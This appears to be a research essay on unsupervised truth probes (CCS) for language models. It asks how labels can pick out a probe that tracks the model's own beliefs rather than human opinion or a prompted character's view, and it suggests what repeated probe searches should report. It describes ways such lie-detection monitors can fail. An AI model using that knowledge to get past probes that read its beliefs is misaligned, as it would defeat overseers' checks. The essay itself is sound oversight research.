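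When they applied the same selection step to two classifiers trained in the usual way, accuracy was only 36.0%. The selection step can't help if neither candidate has learned to recognize the bird. Their version of an earlier method, which encourages variety by making the classifiers' gradients orthogonal, did no better, at 33.4%. These are image classifiers from 2022, so we can't expect the same numbers for truth probes. But the comparison is a reason not to rely on orthogonality to produce candidates that behave differently.

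Labels from an easier task can also fail to distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks something else. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labeled number comparisons and applied it to political claims. Its outputs matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy, as did those of a probe trained on a mixture of the CCS loss and the number comparisons. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so labels for them can't show that a probe will track political leaning on other claims.

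Another option is to combine the candidates instead of choosing one. *Project and Probe* (2023) learns a set of orthogonal directions that predict the labels in one dataset, then uses a few labeled examples from a new dataset to fit a classifier on those directions. On four datasets, this improved performance by 5–15% over methods such as ordinary linear probes when labels were scarce. With twenty truth directions, the classifier would need only twenty weights, but fitting them would still require labels from the kind of question the probe will be used on.

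### What if every candidate makes mistakes?

The log₂ K rule assumes that one candidate is always right, so a single mistake is enough to exclude any other. Real probes make mistakes, so this rule would soon exclude them all. In the example with four classifiers and 100 points, one label from each group of 25 would eliminate all four.

When the candidates are imperfect, we have to compare their scores, and the number of labels this takes depends on how much their mistakes overlap. The next table compares a 92% accurate probe with a 91% accurate one. The last column shows roughly how many of the questions the probes disagree on we would have to label for the better probe to be right on most of them 95% of the time.

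| Overlap between the mistakes | Questions in dispute | Only the 92% probe is right | Only the 91% probe is right | Disputed labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 91% probe repeats all of the other's mistakes | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| Strong overlap | 9% | 5% | 4% | 220 |
| Independent mistakes | 15.6% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 650 |
| No shared mistakes | 17% | 9% | 8% | 780 |

The second row uses a within-group correlation of 0.72, the value at which twenty 92%-accurate probes would be 95% accurate when combined. If Roger's probes were like this, choosing between the first two would take about 220 labels on disputed questions, or about 2,400 on random ones, which is a lot of work for one percentage point of accuracy.

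We need the fewest labels when the candidates track different things. If one probe tracks the truth and another tracks a common opinion, a single question on which the opinion is wrong can distinguish them. Ranking twenty noisy copies of the same feature could take thousands of labels, but on familiar questions it would hardly matter which one we chose.

### How much does the loss rule out?

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss alone eliminates no candidates if there are no limits on the kind of probe. They showed that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have zero loss, and that any probe can be changed to give any labeling without changing its loss.

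To change the answer to a question, we replace each output p with 1 − p. If a probe gives the halves of a pair 0.90 and 0.20, the outputs become 0.10 and 0.80. Under the symmetric loss, the consistency term is 0.01 before and after, since the outputs sum to 1.10 and then to 0.90. The confidence term is also 0.01 both times. We can do this separately for each of 1,000 questions, so all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings are possible, and choosing one takes 1,000 labels, as many as labeling every question ourselves.

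Linear probes can't usually flip their answers on arbitrary questions, but a commenter on Burns's 2022 proposal described a case where they can. Suppose a model has one activation for each fact, which is 1 when a text asserts the fact and −1 when the text denies it, and all other activations are zero. A linear probe can then put a large positive or negative weight on each activation, and every choice of signs gives a loss close to zero. With three facts there are eight such probes, and choosing among them takes three labels, one for each fact.

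The commenter thought that real models probably don't store every fact separately but might store facts in groups, such as those that members of one political party believe. A hundred groups with independent signs would allow 2¹⁰⁰ labelings, and choosing among them would take 100 labels. Someone replied that a model has too few parameters to have exponentially many features. The commenter answered that the argument was about directions with low loss, and that a model's 100 features can be combined in a huge number of ways without the model storing any of the combinations.

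In practice, the training method determines which of these labelings a search returns, and this tends to be the one most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding an opinion from their invented character Alice to film reviews. This time the prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. In Chinchilla, CCS and two other unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice's opinion had to appear several times in the prompt to have a similar effect.

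The probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. The researchers point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

In the experiment where Alice answers wrongly only about companies, the probes that learned her answers agree with those that learned the correct answers on every other topic, such as animals and films. Labels on those topics therefore can't separate the two groups, however many there are, but one correct label on a text about a company could. The effect didn't appear in the instruction-trained T5, where the probes were accurate on both kinds of text.

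### What a human would say

The most important dispute is whether the probes detect truth or what a human would say. It is also the hardest to settle with labels, because the two are the same on easy questions. A probe for human opinion would be accurate on film reviews and reading questions, and so would its orthogonal copies. Accuracy that persists for twenty rounds, or two hundred, therefore doesn't show which feature the probes detect.

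People supplied or checked the answers in most such datasets, so a probe that predicts their opinions might score higher than one that predicts the truth. Burns suspected that models at the time had only a feature for what a human would say, and that a separate feature for the model's own beliefs would appear once models knew more than people. If he was right, all of Roger's accurate probes detected human opinion.

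Trusted labels can help if they cover questions that most people get wrong but someone has reliably checked. TruthfulQA contains such questions, but results on it depend on the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised methods applied to Chinchilla did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths. The candidates can therefore vary with the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues saw no principled way to choose a prompt without labels.

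Burns suggested telling the probes apart by their confidence on questions that no human could answer. A probe for human opinion should give probabilities near 50% on these questions, while a probe for the model's beliefs could be confident. A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong. Burns replied that the test could use only questions on which people clearly have no opinion.

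The test would also need probes that are less confident when a statement has no correct answer, and current ones don't meet that requirement. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. They measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean the method was equally confident on both kinds of statement. No unsupervised method on Llama 3.1 70B reached 60%, even though some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

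There may also be many more than two viewpoints. Burns thought it would rarely be useful for a model to represent what a particular person, such as Bill Gates, would think, unless the prompt asked for it. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that predicting internet text requires knowing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. Their experiments don't settle the matter, because Alice was always in the prompt, which is the exception Burns allowed.

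About ten well-chosen labels would be enough to pick out one viewpoint from a thousand, so a long list would not be a serious problem by itself. But the labels would have to come from questions on which the viewpoints differ, and if the model knows more than we do, we can't label the most important of those questions.

In a 2024 talk about the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Varma suggested looking inside the model for differences between how it represents truth and how it represents other consistent features. The commenter who described the case with one activation per fact proposed keeping all the prominent, consistent probes and treating an action as safe only if every one of them classifies it as safe. This would raise many false alarms, because any probe that tracks a mistaken viewpoint could cause a good action to be rejected. But nobody would have to identify the probe for the model's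 own beliefs, as long as it is among them.

### What a repeated search should report

Roger reported the accuracy of each round but not how often the rounds agreed. Researchers who saved each probe's predictions during the search could report much more, mostly without extra labels.

How often a probe agrees with those from earlier rounds should be compared with the rate expected from their accuracies. A 92% probe and a 91% probe must agree on between 83% and 99% of the questions, and would agree on 84.4% if their mistakes were independent. Agreement of 85%, only slightly above that rate, would therefore mean that they share few mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison for CCS and principal component analysis, and found that the two always agreed more often than independent methods would. Twenty rounds give 190 pairs to compare. The number of distinct labelings, and the share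 of questions on which at least one probe differs from the others, would show whether the differences between pairs accumulate across rounds.

The report should list the statements on which probes from different rounds disagree, with labels for a sample of them. It should also include results on statements chosen to separate likely alternatives, such as negated sentences, common misconceptions and prompts that contain someone's opinion. If all twenty probes agree on these, there is much less reason to count them as twenty separate candidates, though they could still share an error that none of the tests reveals.

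Roger's later rounds lack a random-direction baseline. In each round, random directions from the remaining space should go through the same tests as the trained probe, including accuracy and how often they agree with the first probe.

The eigenvalues that Schouten and Bloem compute can indicate, before the search begins, that it may find several candidates. On Amazon reviews, where one value stood out, all 30 CCS runs from different random starts reached 94% accuracy. On SNLI, the values declined more gradually, and accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across runs. A gradual decline suggests that the contrast pairs differ in several ways, as they did on COPA. Later rounds are then more likely to produce labelings that really differ, so it makes sense to look for disputed statements before collecting any labels.
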